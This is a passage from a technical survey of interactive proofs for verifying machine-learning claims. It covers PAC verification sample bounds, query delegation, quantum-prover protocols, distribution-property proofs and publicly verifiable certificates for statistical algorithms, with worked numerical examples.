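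Many small coefficients in a group can outweigh the largest one in a sum of squares, but they count for much less in a sum of fourth powers. For example, if a group contains one coefficient of 0.5 and 7,500 coefficients of 0.01, the squares of the small ones add up to 0.75, compared with 0.25 for the large one. Their fourth powers add up to only 0.000075, compared with 0.0625, so the fourth root of the group's total is almost exactly 0.5. The verifier can estimate this total by averaging the product of the labels at four suitably chosen inputs, and the number of such averages it needs does not depend on n.

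This check uses Q label queries, which the verifier again delegates to the prover. The verifier puts an input whose label it already knows at a random position among the Q inputs and chooses the other inputs to fit it. Each input on its own is uniformly random, so the prover cannot tell which one is the test. If the prover lies about one label, the verifier misses the lie with probability 1 − 1/Q.

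To make lying risky, the verifier prepares about 200·Q·ln(1/δ) sets of queries, each with its own test input. With Q = 1,000 and 95% confidence, that is about 600,000 sets. If the prover lies in 3,000 or more of them, it has at most a 5% chance of escaping detection. If it lies in fewer, at most 0.5% of the sets are corrupted, and the verifier can safely use the majority result.

The method also works for other algorithms if they choose all their queries in advance and the verifier can build the rest of a set around a given test input. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* applies it to two more classes, again with uniformly random inputs and fixed labels.

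The first class consists of circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates. Nobody knows how to learn these circuits efficiently from random examples, even when one of them fits the data perfectly. In the agnostic case, a learner that used only random examples and ran in quasi-polynomial time (2 to the power of a polynomial in log n) would also solve LPN in quasi-polynomial time. With a prover that can make queries, the verifier needs quasi-polynomial time and a quasi-polynomial number of random examples.

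The guarantee is weak, however. The loss of the verifier's model may exceed the best possible loss by a factor of (log n)^(16D+8), where D is the number of layers. For two layers and n = 1,024 input bits, this factor is 10^40, ignoring constants. The proof also requires that the best possible loss is not negligibly small. The theorem therefore describes how resource requirements grow for very long inputs, and it gives no useful bound at this size.

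The second class consists of *k-juntas*, functions that depend on only k of the n input bits. The guarantee has no extra factor, and the verifier needs 2^k·poly(k/ε) examples, regardless of n. The honest prover needs on the order of k·2^k·log n/ε² random examples, so the verifier's saving in data is at most modest, because log n is only about 20 even for a million input bits. The verifier benefits more from leaving the slow search for the k relevant bits to the prover.

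### Noisy labels and quantum provers

Caro, Hinsche and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Learning*, replace the prover that makes queries with one that has a quantum computer and quantum data. Their verifier is an ordinary computer with access to random examples or statistical queries. They also drop the assumption that an input always has the same label.

A quantum example combines all possible inputs and their labels in a single quantum state. A short quantum computation on one such state succeeds half the time. When it succeeds, it outputs a subset of the input bits, and each subset appears with probability almost equal to the square of its coefficient. If the labels follow a parity with 10% errors, the secret subset has a coefficient of 0.8, so it appears in about 64% of successful runs. The prover can therefore find every large coefficient quickly. Caro and colleagues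 had to define a new kind of quantum example to make this work with noisy labels, in which each copy uses a fresh random choice of labels.

The prover lists all the parities with sizeable coefficients. The verifier can no longer catch lies by comparing labels, so it estimates these coefficients from its own data and adds up their squares. It must know in advance roughly what this sum should be. Suppose the sum should be 0.64, from one coefficient of 0.6 and another of about 0.53. If the prover omits the first, the sum of squares is only 0.28, and the verifier rejects.

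Knowing the total is a strong assumption. If only one coefficient is large, the verifier can work out from the total how good the best parity is, and could just test the proposed model against that figure. The check is more useful when several parities matter, because the verifier cannot then work out the largest coefficient from the total. Caro and colleagues also assume that inputs are uniformly random and that only a few coefficients are sizeable. They prove that relaxing the restrictions on the data in any meaningful way would make the verifier much less efficient.

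When verifiers see random examples, the claim that they need the prover depends, as before, on the assumption that learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. When they can make only statistical queries, the claim needs no assumption, because Kearns proved that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from such queries.

*Classical Verification of Quantum Learning Advantages with Noises* (2024) gives a version for parities that tolerates a noise level of up to τ²/10 in the prover's quantum computer, where τ is the size of the smallest coefficient that matters. If τ is 0.1, the limit is 0.001. The advantage of quantum data depends on knowing the input distribution. Caro and colleagues show that if a learner has to succeed on every distribution, quantum data reduces the number of examples it needs by at most a logarithmic factor.

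### Saving labels when inputs are cheap

Often inputs are plentiful and only labels are expensive. A hospital may have a million scans on file but have to pay a radiologist to label each one. For such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a simpler method called query delegation. The verifier hides some inputs whose labels it already has among a large number of unlabelled ones, and sends them all to the prover to label. It rejects if the prover mislabels any of the inputs it can check. Otherwise, it trains its own model on the prover's labels.

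The verifier needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε labels, regardless of the VC dimension. Suppose that ε = 0.05 and the verifier wants to detect a prover that mislabels more than 1.25% of the inputs. About 300 hidden labels are enough for 97.5% confidence, because the chance that none of them falls on a mislabeled input is at most 0.9875^300, or about 2.3%. Learning a class of VC dimension 1,000 to the same accuracy takes about 400,000 labels, ignoring constants.

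A prover can still give a few wrong labels without being caught, so the training method has to tolerate them, as picking the model with the fewest errors on the sample does. If 1.25% of the labels are wrong, each model's error rate on the sample changes by at most 1.25 percentage points, so the difference between any two models' error rates changes by at most 2.5 percentage points, which is half of ε.

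Unlike the Goldreich–Levin protocol, this method works for any input distribution from which the verifier can efficiently draw inputs. It still requires fixed labels. Because the verifier has to do the training, the method helps only with classes that can be learned efficiently from random examples. If LPN is hard, sparse sums of parities can't be learned that way, and the verifier needs the more elaborate protocol.

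Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for published claims. Everyone uses the same public list of random inputs, and the prover publishes a label for each. Anyone who can obtain labels for a few inputs of their choice can later check a random selection and train a model on the rest, without contacting the prover. A research group could publish its labels once, and each sceptical reader would need to repeat only a few hundred of the measurements.

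The prover can take over the training as well, if the honest prover may use unlimited computing power. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* shows that the verifier needs only about 1/ε labelled examples for any class of functions and any input distribution, provided each input has a fixed label. The honest prover finds the best model by exhaustive search, which no real company could carry out, and proves that it did this correctly. The result covers even the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which no efficient algorithm can learn if standard cryptography is secure.

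## How few examples a verifier can use, 2021–2026

For d thresholds, the verifier needs about √d random examples, while a learner needs about d. Goldwasser and colleagues also found hypothesis classes for which verification takes almost as many examples as learning, at least when the verifier has to output a member of the class. Their count includes unlabelled inputs, so query delegation, which reduces only the number of labels, does not remove this limit.

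### A class for which the verifier saves almost nothing

Each function in the class labels exactly half of the 2d² possible inputs 1 and the other half 0. Goldwasser and colleagues pick the functions at random, and few enough of them that the VC dimension is at most on the order of d log d. They consider data in which every label is 1. A function is then wrong exactly on the inputs it labels 0, so the best function is the one for which those inputs are least likely to occur. To choose it, the verifier has to know something about the input distribution.

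When d = 1,000, there are 2 million possible inputs. If all of them are equally likely, every function in the class has a loss of 0.5, so the verifier has to accept whichever one an honest prover proposes. If instead the only inputs that occur are the million that some function f labels 1, then f has a loss of 0. The functions are different enough that every other one has a loss of at least 0.25, so for small ε the verifier may output only f.

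A dishonest prover can now behave as if all 2 million inputs were equally likely. The verifier can detect this only if inputs repeat more often than they would if that were true, and 100 examples have at most a 0.5% chance of containing any repeat. Without repeats, the examples look the same as they would if all inputs were equally likely, so the verifier accepts some function, just as it would from an honest prover. But many choices of f fit those 100 inputs, and the accepted function is right for only one of those choices. To avoid this mistake, the verifier needs enough examples for repeats to occur, on the order of √(2d²), or about d.

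A learner needs about d log d examples for a fixed ε, so the verifier saves at most a logarithmic factor, whatever kind of data the prover has. The result depends on requiring the output to belong to the class. Every label is 1, so a verifier that could output any model would accept "always answer 1" after checking it on about 1/ε² examples. Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, think it likely that for some classes even such a verifier needs about d examples, but they did not prove it.

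### Every class needs at least √d

Mutreja and Shafer proved that for every class of VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² random examples. Learning takes on the order of d/ε², so the saving is at most quadratic in d. Their result ruled out the possibility that a verifier for some class would need only about log d examples.

The proof uses a set of d inputs that the class can label in all 2^d ways. Each input has its own coin, and an example is a random input from the set together with the result of tossing its coin. Either all the coins are fair, or each lands on a secretly chosen side 70% of the time. Every model has a loss of 0.5 if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, some model in the class predicts the favoured side of every coin and has a loss of 0.3.

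Suppose a PAC verification protocol exists for this class, with ε = 0.05. Anyone could use it to find out whether the coins are biased, without the help of a real prover:

1. Toss fair coins to produce artificial data, and run the honest prover's program on them.
2. Give the verifier examples from the real coins, and let the two programs interact.
3. If the verifier rejects, conclude that the coins are biased. If it outputs a model, estimate the model's loss on a few hundred fresh examples, and conclude that the coins are biased if the loss is clearly below 0.5.

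If the real coins are fair, the artificial data come from the right distribution and the simulated prover is honest. By completeness, the verifier outputs a model, which must have a loss of 0.5. If the real coins are biased, the simulated prover has the wrong data and counts as dishonest, so by soundness the verifier rejects or outputs a model with a loss of at most 0.35. The simulated prover uses no real data, so the verifier's own examples, plus the few hundred extra ones, must be enough to detect the bias.

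Detecting the bias takes many examples because the favoured sides are random and secret, so one toss of each coin reveals nothing. Evidence appears only when the same coin is tossed twice. The two tosses agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) if the coin is biased and 50% of the time if it is fair. As in the birthday paradox, m examples from d coins contain about m²/2d pairs of tosses of the same coin, so 1,000 examples from a million coins contain half a pair on average. A sample of far fewer than √d examples therefore usually contains no evidence of bias.

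The same reasoning explains the factor 1/ε². A bias proportional to ε raises the rate of agreement by an amount proportional to ε², and detecting an excess that small takes about 1/ε⁴ pairs. Setting m²/d equal to 1/ε⁴ gives m = √d/ε². Liam Paninski proved in 2008 that no test can reduce this number of examples by more than a constant factor.

### A protocol for unions of intervals

Mutreja and Shafer also gave a protocol that matches the lower bound's dependence on d. It covers rules that answer 1 when a number falls into any of d intervals, such as a laboratory's rule for flagging abnormal readings. The protocol works as follows:

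1. The prover divides the number line into about 12d/ε cells of equal probability. For each cell, it states how often each label occurs.
2. The verifier runs an identity test to check this description against its own examples, and rejects if the test fails.
3. Otherwise, the verifier computes which union of d intervals makes the fewest errors according to the description, and outputs it.

The description leaves out where the labels lie within each cell, but this adds little error because a union of d intervals has only 2d endpoints. In a cell without an endpoint, the rule gives the same answer everywhere, so the label frequencies determine its errors exactly. The cells with endpoints have a total probability of at most about ε/6. The description therefore gives the loss of every rule in the class to within ε/2, and the rule with the lowest loss under the description has a true loss within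 ε of the best in the class. The certificates for thresholds gave only a lower bound on the best loss, so their guarantee had a factor of 2 that this one avoids.

The verifier needs on the order of √d/ε^2.5 examples. With a million intervals and ε = 0.1, the numbers compare as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Who needs the examples | Formula | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Any verifier, at least | √d/ε² | 100,000 |
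| Verifier in this protocol | √d/ε^2.5 | about 300,000 |
| Learner | d/ε² | 100 million |
| Honest prover in this protocol | d²/ε⁴ | 10 quadrillion |

The verifier needs about 300 times fewer examples than a learner, but the honest prover needs 100 million times more. The prover needs so many because, as with thresholds, the identity test tolerates only very small errors in the description.

### Why some claims are still cheap to check

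When some model in the class is nearly perfect, the verifier needs only about 1/ε² examples, however large d is. This is consistent with the √d bound, which applies to protocols that must work for every distribution. The proof of that bound relies on coins that no model can predict well, which cannot occur when some model is nearly perfect. A verifier can try the 1/ε²-example test first and use the longer protocol only if the proposed model's loss is above ε.

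The bound also does not apply to the protocols that need only about 1/ε labels for any class, because they assume that each input has one fixed label, whereas a coin can land differently each time it is flipped.

Mutreja and Shafer give another example of how much a promise can reduce the number of examples needed, which can be illustrated with couples. Suppose n people are all in couples, and each observation reveals one couple at random. A learner has to see nearly all the couples to know who is paired with whom. If a prover supplies a list that pairs everyone off, the verifier only has to check that the couples it observes are on the list. If 5% of the real couples are missing from the list, 60 observations will reveal a missing couple with probability above 95%, whatever n is.

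But if some people may be single, the prover could add fake couples to the list. Every couple the verifier observed would still be on it, so the verifier could detect the fake ones only by noticing that real couples repeated too often, which takes on the order of √n observations.

### Testing against a limited set of distinguishers

VC dimension alone probably does not determine how many examples a verifier needs, because verifying unions of intervals takes about √d examples and verifying the balanced functions appears to take more. In July 2026, Bun and colleagues linked the number of examples needed to a problem in distribution testing.

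An ordinary identity tester has to detect any sizeable difference between a stated distribution and the real source. If the stated distribution is uniform over strings of 100 bits, this takes on the order of 2^50 samples, or about 10^15. Bun and colleagues require the tester to detect only those differences that show up in a limited set F of yes-or-no tests, called distinguishers. In their example, researchers have the records of patients with a certain disease and want to know whether any small decision tree picks out a group that is overrepresented among them. The *fooling distance* between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference that any distinguisher shows:

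dist(P, Q) = the maximum, over all f in F, of |P(f = 1) − Q(f = 1)|.

If the distinguishers have VC dimension d, a tester never needs more than about d/ε² samples, and for some sets it needs far fewer.

Such a tester gives a PAC verification protocol. The prover sends a full description of the distribution and the model that is best on it. The verifier can confirm without any data that no other model in the class does better on the description. It then tests the description against its own examples, using the distinguisher "h mislabels this example" for each model h in the class. If no distinguisher shows a difference above ε/2, then every model's true loss is within ε/2 of its loss on the description, and the proposed model is within ε of the best. The description may be badly wrong in ways that don't change any model's loss by much.

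Conversely, Bun and colleagues turn a verification protocol into a tester for sources whose labels are fair coin tosses. They do this by running the protocol with a simulated prover, as Mutreja and Shafer did. A lower bound on the number of examples a tester needs then implies one for verifiers.

Bun and colleagues' lower bound uses *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. When m inputs are drawn and labeled by coin toss, the Rademacher complexity is the average share of labels that the best-fitting model in the class gets right minus the average share it gets wrong. It is 1 if the class can fit any labels on those inputs, and it approaches 0 as m grows. They prove that if it is above 4ε for m inputs, the verifier needs at least on the order of √m examples, provided m is large enough compared with 1/ε⁴.

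This proof also depends on repeats. It takes m inputs from the assumed distribution and splits them at random into two halves. If the class can fit noise on m inputs, some model in it distinguishes the halves, so a source that draws from only one half differs detectably from the assumed distribution. But a tester that draws far fewer than √m examples sees no repeats, so it cannot tell that source from the assumed distribution.

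This bound depends on which inputs are likely, unlike the bound based on VC dimension. It applies to testable protocols, in which the honest prover has to succeed only if the inputs follow an assumed distribution. The exact number of examples the verifier needs in these protocols is still uncertain, because the best general upper bound is about m and the lower bound is √m.

Existing testers now yield new protocols. For unions of intervals, the verifier needs only √d/ε² examples, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. In the example with a million intervals, this reduces the number from about 300,000 to 100,000. Bun and colleagues also give the first protocol for unions of k disjoint rectangles, or boxes in higher dimensions. For a fixed number of dimensions, the number of examples the verifier needs grows like k^(6/7) times a power of log k and a large power of 1/ε.

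The result for rectangles is of theoretical interest only. With a million rectangles in the plane, k^(6/7) is smaller than k by a factor of about 7, but the (log k)² factor is about 190, which outweighs the saving. The power of 1/ε also grows extremely fast with the number of dimensions. For both classes, Bun and colleagues assume the honest prover knows the whole distribution and do not limit the length of its message. They suspect that versions with an efficient prover exist.

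### Proving facts about the data themselves

In these protocols, the prover's description is a claim about the data. Such claims can also matter when no model is involved, as when a seller says that a collection of wildlife photographs covers at least 800,000 of a million species. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) introduced interactive proofs for such claims. The verifier draws samples from the distribution and questions the prover. It must accept if the distribution has the claimed property and reject if it is far from every distribution that has the property.

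Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum have since designed protocols for many properties that do not depend on the names of the outcomes, such as how many different outcomes occur. *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) summarises the results. With N possible outcomes, their verifier needs about √N samples and their honest prover about N. Without a prover, checking how many outcomes occur takes on the order of N/log N samples. When N is one million, that is about 72,000 samples, compared with 1,000 for the verifier, ignoring other factors. But Chiesa and Gur showed that a prover does not reduce the number of samples needed to check that all N outcomes are equally likely, which is about √N either way.

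*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) extends the √N bound to almost any property that a computer can check efficiently from a description of the distribution. Its protocols are arguments rather than proofs, which means they are sound only if the prover cannot find two messages that a certain hash function maps to the same short output.

The verifier may also have private data, such as patient records, that its questions could reveal to the prover. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) begins the study of protocols that protect the privacy of the verifier's sample.

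In all of Herman and Rothblum's protocols, the honest prover has to learn nearly the whole distribution. Their 2025 paper shows that this is often unavoidable. One example is the claim that all the outcomes that occur are equally likely, without specifying which ones occur. With N possible outcomes, testing this claim without a prover takes about N^(2/3) samples, or 10,000 for a million outcomes. Herman and Rothblum prove that if the verifier uses far fewer samples than this, the honest prover needs on the order of N. An analyst with only enough data to run the test therefore can't prove the result to a verifier with far less.

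To see why, suppose that the honest prover needs only a small fraction of N samples. It can send them all to the verifier, which can then run the rest of the prover's program itself. Now suppose a tester wants to check whether an unknown source has the property. The tester mixes that source half and half with an artificial source that has the property, and renames all the outcomes at random. A small sample from the artificial half, with the right pattern of repeats, looks like an honest prover's sample from the mixture. The tester can therefore fake the prover's message without drawing anything from the unknown source. The verifier's own samples must then be enough to test that source, so the verifier needs as many as a tester does.

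The result also covers arguments, so cryptography does not help. Herman and Rothblum prove similar limits for claims about how many outcomes occur and how often samples repeat.

Goldreich and Rothblum (2025), in *On doubly-sublinear interactive proofs for distributions*, show that for some artificial properties, the verifier can use fewer samples than a tester without a prover, and the prover can use fewer than a learner. In their basic example, each sample is a point on the graph of an unknown polynomial of degree d, over a finite set of numbers. Any d values of a random polynomial look completely random, so a tester without a prover needs more than d samples. A prover with a modest multiple of d samples can find a polynomial that fits them and send it to the verifier, which checks it on about 1/ε² points. To make learning harder than testing, Goldreich and Rothblum attach an arbitrary extra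 bit to each point. The tester and the prover can ignore these bits, but a learner has to find out how they behave.

The negative result does not directly apply to PAC verification, which compares models instead of testing a fixed property. But the honest provers for thresholds and intervals also need far more data than a learner, and a seller would have to pay for that data.

### What a quadratic saving is worth for very large models

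Suppose a class has a VC dimension of one trillion. With ε = 0.1, the lower bound for verification is on the order of 100 million labelled examples, compared with 100 trillion for learning. With ε = 0.01, the verification bound rises to 10 billion. The relative saving is very large, but few buyers could collect even 100 million labelled examples to check a purchase.

Even this comparison may mean little for large neural networks. A network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights, yet networks often do well on new data after training on far fewer than d/ε² examples. The formula describes the worst possible distribution, and real data are evidently easier to learn from. A protocol that made suitable assumptions about the data might therefore also need fewer than √d/ε² examples, but its guarantee would depend on those assumptions.

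A seller with an excellent neural network could also be unable to show that no other network of the same size is much better. As Mutreja and Shafer note, nobody has proved that the standard way of training these networks finds a model close to the best in its class. The protocols that need only about √d examples all rely on the simple structure of thresholds or intervals, which neural networks lack.

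A buyer can instead compare the network with a simpler class. The number of examples then depends on the VC dimension of that class and not on the size of the network, because estimating the network's loss takes only about 1/ε² examples. For example, checking that a network does nearly as well as the best rule made up of 1,000 intervals takes about 3,000 examples with ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. That number is practical, but a buyer who pays for a large network expects it to do much better than such a rule. Mutreja and Shafer suggest comparing the network with what a particular training algorithm would produce. For some algorithms that learn from statistical queries, they prove that the reduction in data is again roughly quadratic.

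## Verifying statistical algorithms and publishing certificates, 2023–2026

A seller who cannot prove that a network is the best of its size may still be able to prove that it is as good as an agreed training method would have made it. Mutreja and Shafer turned this idea into a definition in 2023. If A is the agreed algorithm, the verifier must either reject or output a model h that satisfies

L(h) ≤ (average loss of A's output) + ε,

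with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition uses A's average loss because the verifier never sees the data from any particular run, so it cannot know how well that run went. If A always finds a nearly best model in some class, this is PAC verification as before. If A has no such guarantee, the verifier learns only that h is about as good as A's typical output. A network stuck in a local minimum passes if A usually gets stuck at a similar loss.

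The new definition also covers tasks without labels. For example, a city might want a camera on at least one end of every road, using as few cameras as possible. Finding the smallest number is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P equals NP. A simple algorithm repeatedly picks a road with no camera at either end and puts one at each end. It uses at most twice the minimum, because the roads it picks share no junctions and each needs at least one camera.

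The algorithm often does better than that. On a network of separate rows of three roads, it uses four cameras per row when it starts from an end, but only two, the minimum, when it starts from the middle. In their 2026 journal version, Mutreja and Shafer give a protocol whose result is nearly as good as the algorithm's own result on the same city. The prover sends a map, and the verifier tests it against randomly observed roads and runs the algorithm on it. With n junctions and a fixed limit on the roads at each, the verifier needs about √n observations. Without a prover, even getting within twice the minimum takes on the order of n observations.

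### Training as a sequence of queries

Mutreja and Shafer's more general results concern algorithms that use data only through statistical queries. Many learning algorithms can work this way, including gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. At each step, gradient descent computes how the average loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. Each rate of change is an average over the data distribution, so the algorithm can obtain it with a statistical query.

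A model with a single weight w shows the pattern. Suppose w is a patient's predicted waiting time, and the loss is the distance between w and the actual waiting time. The gradient is the share of patients who wait less than w minus the share who wait longer. If w starts at 40 minutes, the first query is for the share of patients who wait less than 40 minutes. If the answer is 0.30, the gradient is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, and with a step size of 10 the algorithm raises w to 44. The next query is for the share who wait less than 44 minutes. If that answer is 0.38, w rises to 46.4, and so on until w is close to the median.

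The second query depends on the first answer. Such queries are called *adaptive*, and they take much more data to answer reliably than queries fixed in advance.

For a fixed list of k queries, one sample of about (ln k)/τ² examples is enough to answer them all to within τ. The logarithm comes from adding up small probabilities of error, as with a finite class of models. The argument fails if someone chooses a query after learning something about the sample, because the query may then measure the features in which the sample is unusual.

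Suppose an analyst has data on 10,000 people, each with 10,000 random yes-or-no features and a label set by a coin toss. The analyst asks how often each feature agrees with the label. The true rate is 50% for every feature, and the sample's 10,000 answers are all very likely to be within 2.5 percentage points of it. The analyst then combines the features into a majority vote, reversing those that agreed less than half the time, and asks how accurate the vote is. It is right about 79% of the time on the same 10,000 people but only 50% of the time on new people. This last answer is off by 29 percentage points, even though the sample was large enough to answer 10,000 queries accurately if they were fixed in advance.

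Drawing fresh data for every query avoids the problem but takes about k/τ² examples. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues instead added random noise to each answer, so that the answers reveal little about any individual example and the analyst cannot learn the sample's peculiarities. The number of examples needed then grows only as √k, up to logarithmic factors. Blanc showed in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023) that computing each answer from a small random part of the sample and reporting it in a few bits is enough.

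Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman proved in 2015 that no efficient method can improve much on √k if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. If each example can hold on the order of k bits of information, the bound applies even to inefficient methods and doesn't require one-way functions.

### Checking the answers afterwards

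In Mutreja and Shafer's 2023 protocol, the verifier runs the algorithm itself, sends each batch of queries to the prover, who has more data, and checks the answers with an identity tester. If the queries in a batch divide the data into at most s categories, the verifier needs about √s/τ² examples. For example, if each batch contains a query for every possible combination of 10,000 regions and τ = 0.05, answering the queries without a prover takes about 4 million examples, while checking the prover's answers takes about 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

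An even simpler check is possible because the queries form a fixed list once the algorithm has finished, even if it chose them adaptively. The verifier can then draw a sample and check all k answers at once, using about (ln k)/τ² examples. Mutreja and Shafer's journal version includes this observation. Ngo and Kim (2026) made it independently in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* and used it to eliminate the interaction between prover and verifier.

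Ngo and Kim remove the interaction because a company that has paid for an expensive training run may not want to answer questions from every user. If it answered only one auditor's questions, other users would have to trust that auditor and hope that the auditor's data resembled their own. Ngo and Kim instead have the learner publish a certificate once, which anyone can check later without contacting the learner.

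For an algorithm that makes no random choices, the scheme works as follows:

1. The learner runs the algorithm, answering each query to within τ/3 on its own data. It publishes the final model and the list of answers.
2. The user runs the same algorithm but takes each answer from the list. This run reproduces the queries, so the learner does not need to publish them. The user rejects if it does not end in the published model.
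3. The user estimates the answers to all k queries to within τ/3 on the user's own data. If any estimate differs from the published answer by more than 2τ/3, the user rejects. Otherwise, the user accepts the model.

In the waiting-time example, the certificate would begin 0.30, 0.38. Starting at 40 minutes, a user can reconstruct the later values, 44 and 46.4, from these two numbers. The user then counts how many of their own patients waited less than 40 minutes and how many waited less than 44.

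If the user accepts, every published answer is within 2τ/3 of an estimate that is within τ/3 of the true value for the user's distribution, so every answer is within τ of the true value. The user has therefore replayed a valid run of the algorithm on their own distribution. If the algorithm reaches its goal whenever its answers are accurate to within τ, the published model meets that goal for the user.

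For a million queries and a tolerance of 0.01, the numbers of examples compare as follows, ignoring constants:

| Task | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, with fresh data for each query | k/τ² | 10 billion |
| Learning, with the best known methods | √k/τ² | 10 million |
| Checking the certificate | (ln k)/τ² | 140,000 |

With the constants included, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about 790,000 for a user who wants 95% confidence, because the user's estimates must be accurate to within τ/3. The learner's sample size also rises. Each answer in the certificate takes only eight or nine bits, so a million answers fit in about a megabyte.

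The saving in examples grows with the number of queries. Checking takes about a fifth as many examples as learning for 1,000 queries and about a seventieth as many for a million.

As in PAC verification, the learner must not know the user's examples. If the user kept reporting which answers had failed and tested each revised certificate on the same sample, the learner could gradually learn about those examples. This feedback would make the queries adaptive again, so the user should draw new data for each revised certificate.

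### Users whose data differ from the learner's

The proof of soundness covers every possible prover and makes no assumption about where the published answers came from. It therefore covers a learner who followed the scheme honestly on patients in another country, whose answers could be wrong for this user. Ngo and Kim call this guarantee *universal soundness*. Whatever the user's distribution is, the user is unlikely to accept a model that fails the goal on it.

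This addresses the problem of a seller's skewed training data. The user does not need to know how the data were collected or how far they differ from the user's own. The two distributions may differ greatly, as long as the differences do not affect the averages that this run of the algorithm used. In the waiting-time example, the learner's patients could be much older than the user's without causing a rejection, provided that similar shares of both groups waited less than 40 minutes, 44 minutes and so on.

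Completeness is much weaker. Ngo and Kim guarantee that the user will accept an honest certificate only in the case where the two distributions are identical. With τ = 0.01, each of a million published answers must be within about 0.67 percentage points of the user's estimate. At a hospital with slightly sicker patients, an honest certificate could easily fail on some early query even if the final model would have suited the hospital well, so the user can conclude little about the model from a rejection.

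With about four times as many examples, the learner could answer every query to within τ/6 instead of τ/3. Users would then still accept if their true averages differed from the learner's by up to τ/6, which is only about 0.17 percentage points when τ = 0.01. Ngo and Kim leave a more general guarantee for similar distributions to future work.

### Choosing among valid runs

A dishonest learner can also exploit the tolerance by changing each answer by up to τ. In the waiting-time example this does little harm, because with τ = 0.01 the final prediction would still lie between about the 49th and 51st percentiles. When training a neural network, however, small changes early in a run can lead to a very different network, which may not be a good one. The certificate then guarantees only that the algorithm could have produced the published model on the user's distribution, and a seller could search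 through the possible models for one that served its own interests.

Mutreja and Shafer describe an extreme case in which an algorithm makes a single query whose true average is 0, receives an answer slightly above 0 but within the tolerance, and reads its output from the last digits of that answer. Every answer within the tolerance is valid, so whoever supplies it can choose the output. Their guarantee therefore compares the verifier's model with what the algorithm would achieve given the worst valid answers.

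The tolerance τ also affects how much data the user needs, because the number of examples grows like 1/τ². Training a network with a million weights requires a million averages at every step. If each is off by 0.01, the errors can form a vector of length 10, which could be much larger than the true gradient. Training would then need either better-chosen queries or a much smaller τ, and therefore many more examples.

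### Computing time, and the limit for whole classes

The user saves data but not computing time, because replaying the algorithm takes about as long as running it, and the user also has to evaluate a million queries on the new sample. Mutreja and Shafer point out that a verifier can pass most of its computation to the prover by using doubly efficient proofs, although these proofs are slow.

The saving in data is consistent with the rule that verifying a class of VC dimension d takes at least on the order of √d/ε² examples. Although ln k can be far smaller than √d, Ngo and Kim use the rule to show that this is impossible for a protocol of this kind that could verify that a model is nearly the best in a class, with a tolerance τ close to ε. Its user would need about (ln k)/ε² examples. This cannot be less than √d/ε², so ln k must be at least on the order of √d, and the number of queries k must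 be at least 2^Ω(√d), where Ω stands for "at least a constant times". For d = 10,000, the exponent is a constant times 100, and 2^100 is about 10^30.

The limit applies to every class, even if the prover and verifier can exchange messages. An algorithm that makes only a million queries at tolerance ε therefore cannot find a nearly best model in a very rich class for every distribution. A smaller tolerance would allow fewer queries, but the user would then need more examples for each check, and the total would still be at least √d/ε². The large saving in data is possible only because the user settles for matching a particular algorithm.

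### Algorithms that make random choices

Training usually starts from random weights. If one starting point in 100 leads to a bad model, a dishonest learner can try starting points until it finds a bad one, run the algorithm faithfully from there and publish a certificate whose answers are all correct.

In a conversation, the verifier could prevent this by choosing the random bits itself. Ngo and Kim replace the conversation with the Fiat–Shamir method, in which the learner must compute the random bits by applying a public hash function to everything in the certificate so far. They prove soundness in the *random oracle model*, which treats the hash function as perfectly random. The result is an argument rather than a proof, because a learner with unlimited computing power could keep changing the certificate until the hash function produced favorable bits.

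The guarantee depends on how often the algorithm draws new random bits after seeing earlier answers. Suppose it does this in ℓ stages, which Ngo and Kim call epochs, and fails with probability γ when the random bits are honest. A dishonest learner that evaluates the hash function t times can then succeed with probability at most

C(t + ℓ, ℓ) · γ,

where C(t + ℓ, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ items from t + ℓ. With a trillion hash evaluations and one epoch, γ must be about 10⁻¹⁴ to keep this bound below 1%. With ten epochs, it must be below 10⁻¹¹⁵. The method therefore suits algorithms that start from random weights and then proceed without further randomness. For training that draws new random bits at each of thousands of steps, the bound is useless.

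The original algorithm must also work when whoever answers its queries knows its random bits, because the learner sees those bits before answering. Some algorithms are reliable only if the bits stay secret. For these, Ngo and Kim return to an interactive protocol. The verifier runs the algorithm, sends the learner one query at a time and checks all the answers at the end. It still needs only about (ln k)/τ² examples.

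### Protecting the user's data

A hospital that announces whether it accepts a certificate could reveal something about its patients. Ngo and Kim give a version of the user's check that satisfies *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one record can affect the outcome. If the privacy parameter is p, adding or changing one patient's record can multiply the probability of either decision by at most e^p, or about 1.105 when p = 0.1.

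The user first calculates how far each published answer is from the estimate on the user's own data. A randomised procedure then selects a discrepancy that is very likely to be close to the largest, and the user accepts if it is small enough. This takes about

(ln k)/τ² + (ln k)/(τp)

examples. For a million queries with τ = 0.01 and p = 0.1, the second term adds only about 14,000 examples to the original 140,000, ignoring constants. Publishing private answers to all million queries could take about a billion examples under the same definition of privacy. The check is so much cheaper because the user reveals only one decision.

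The method does not protect the privacy of the people in the learner's data. An honest learner can protect it by adding suitable noise to the published answers, with little extra overhead because such noise also helps with adaptive queries. A dishonest learner could leave the noise out, so Ngo and Kim suggest combining their check with existing cryptographic certificates showing that a learner has added the required noise.

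### Checking advice about strategies

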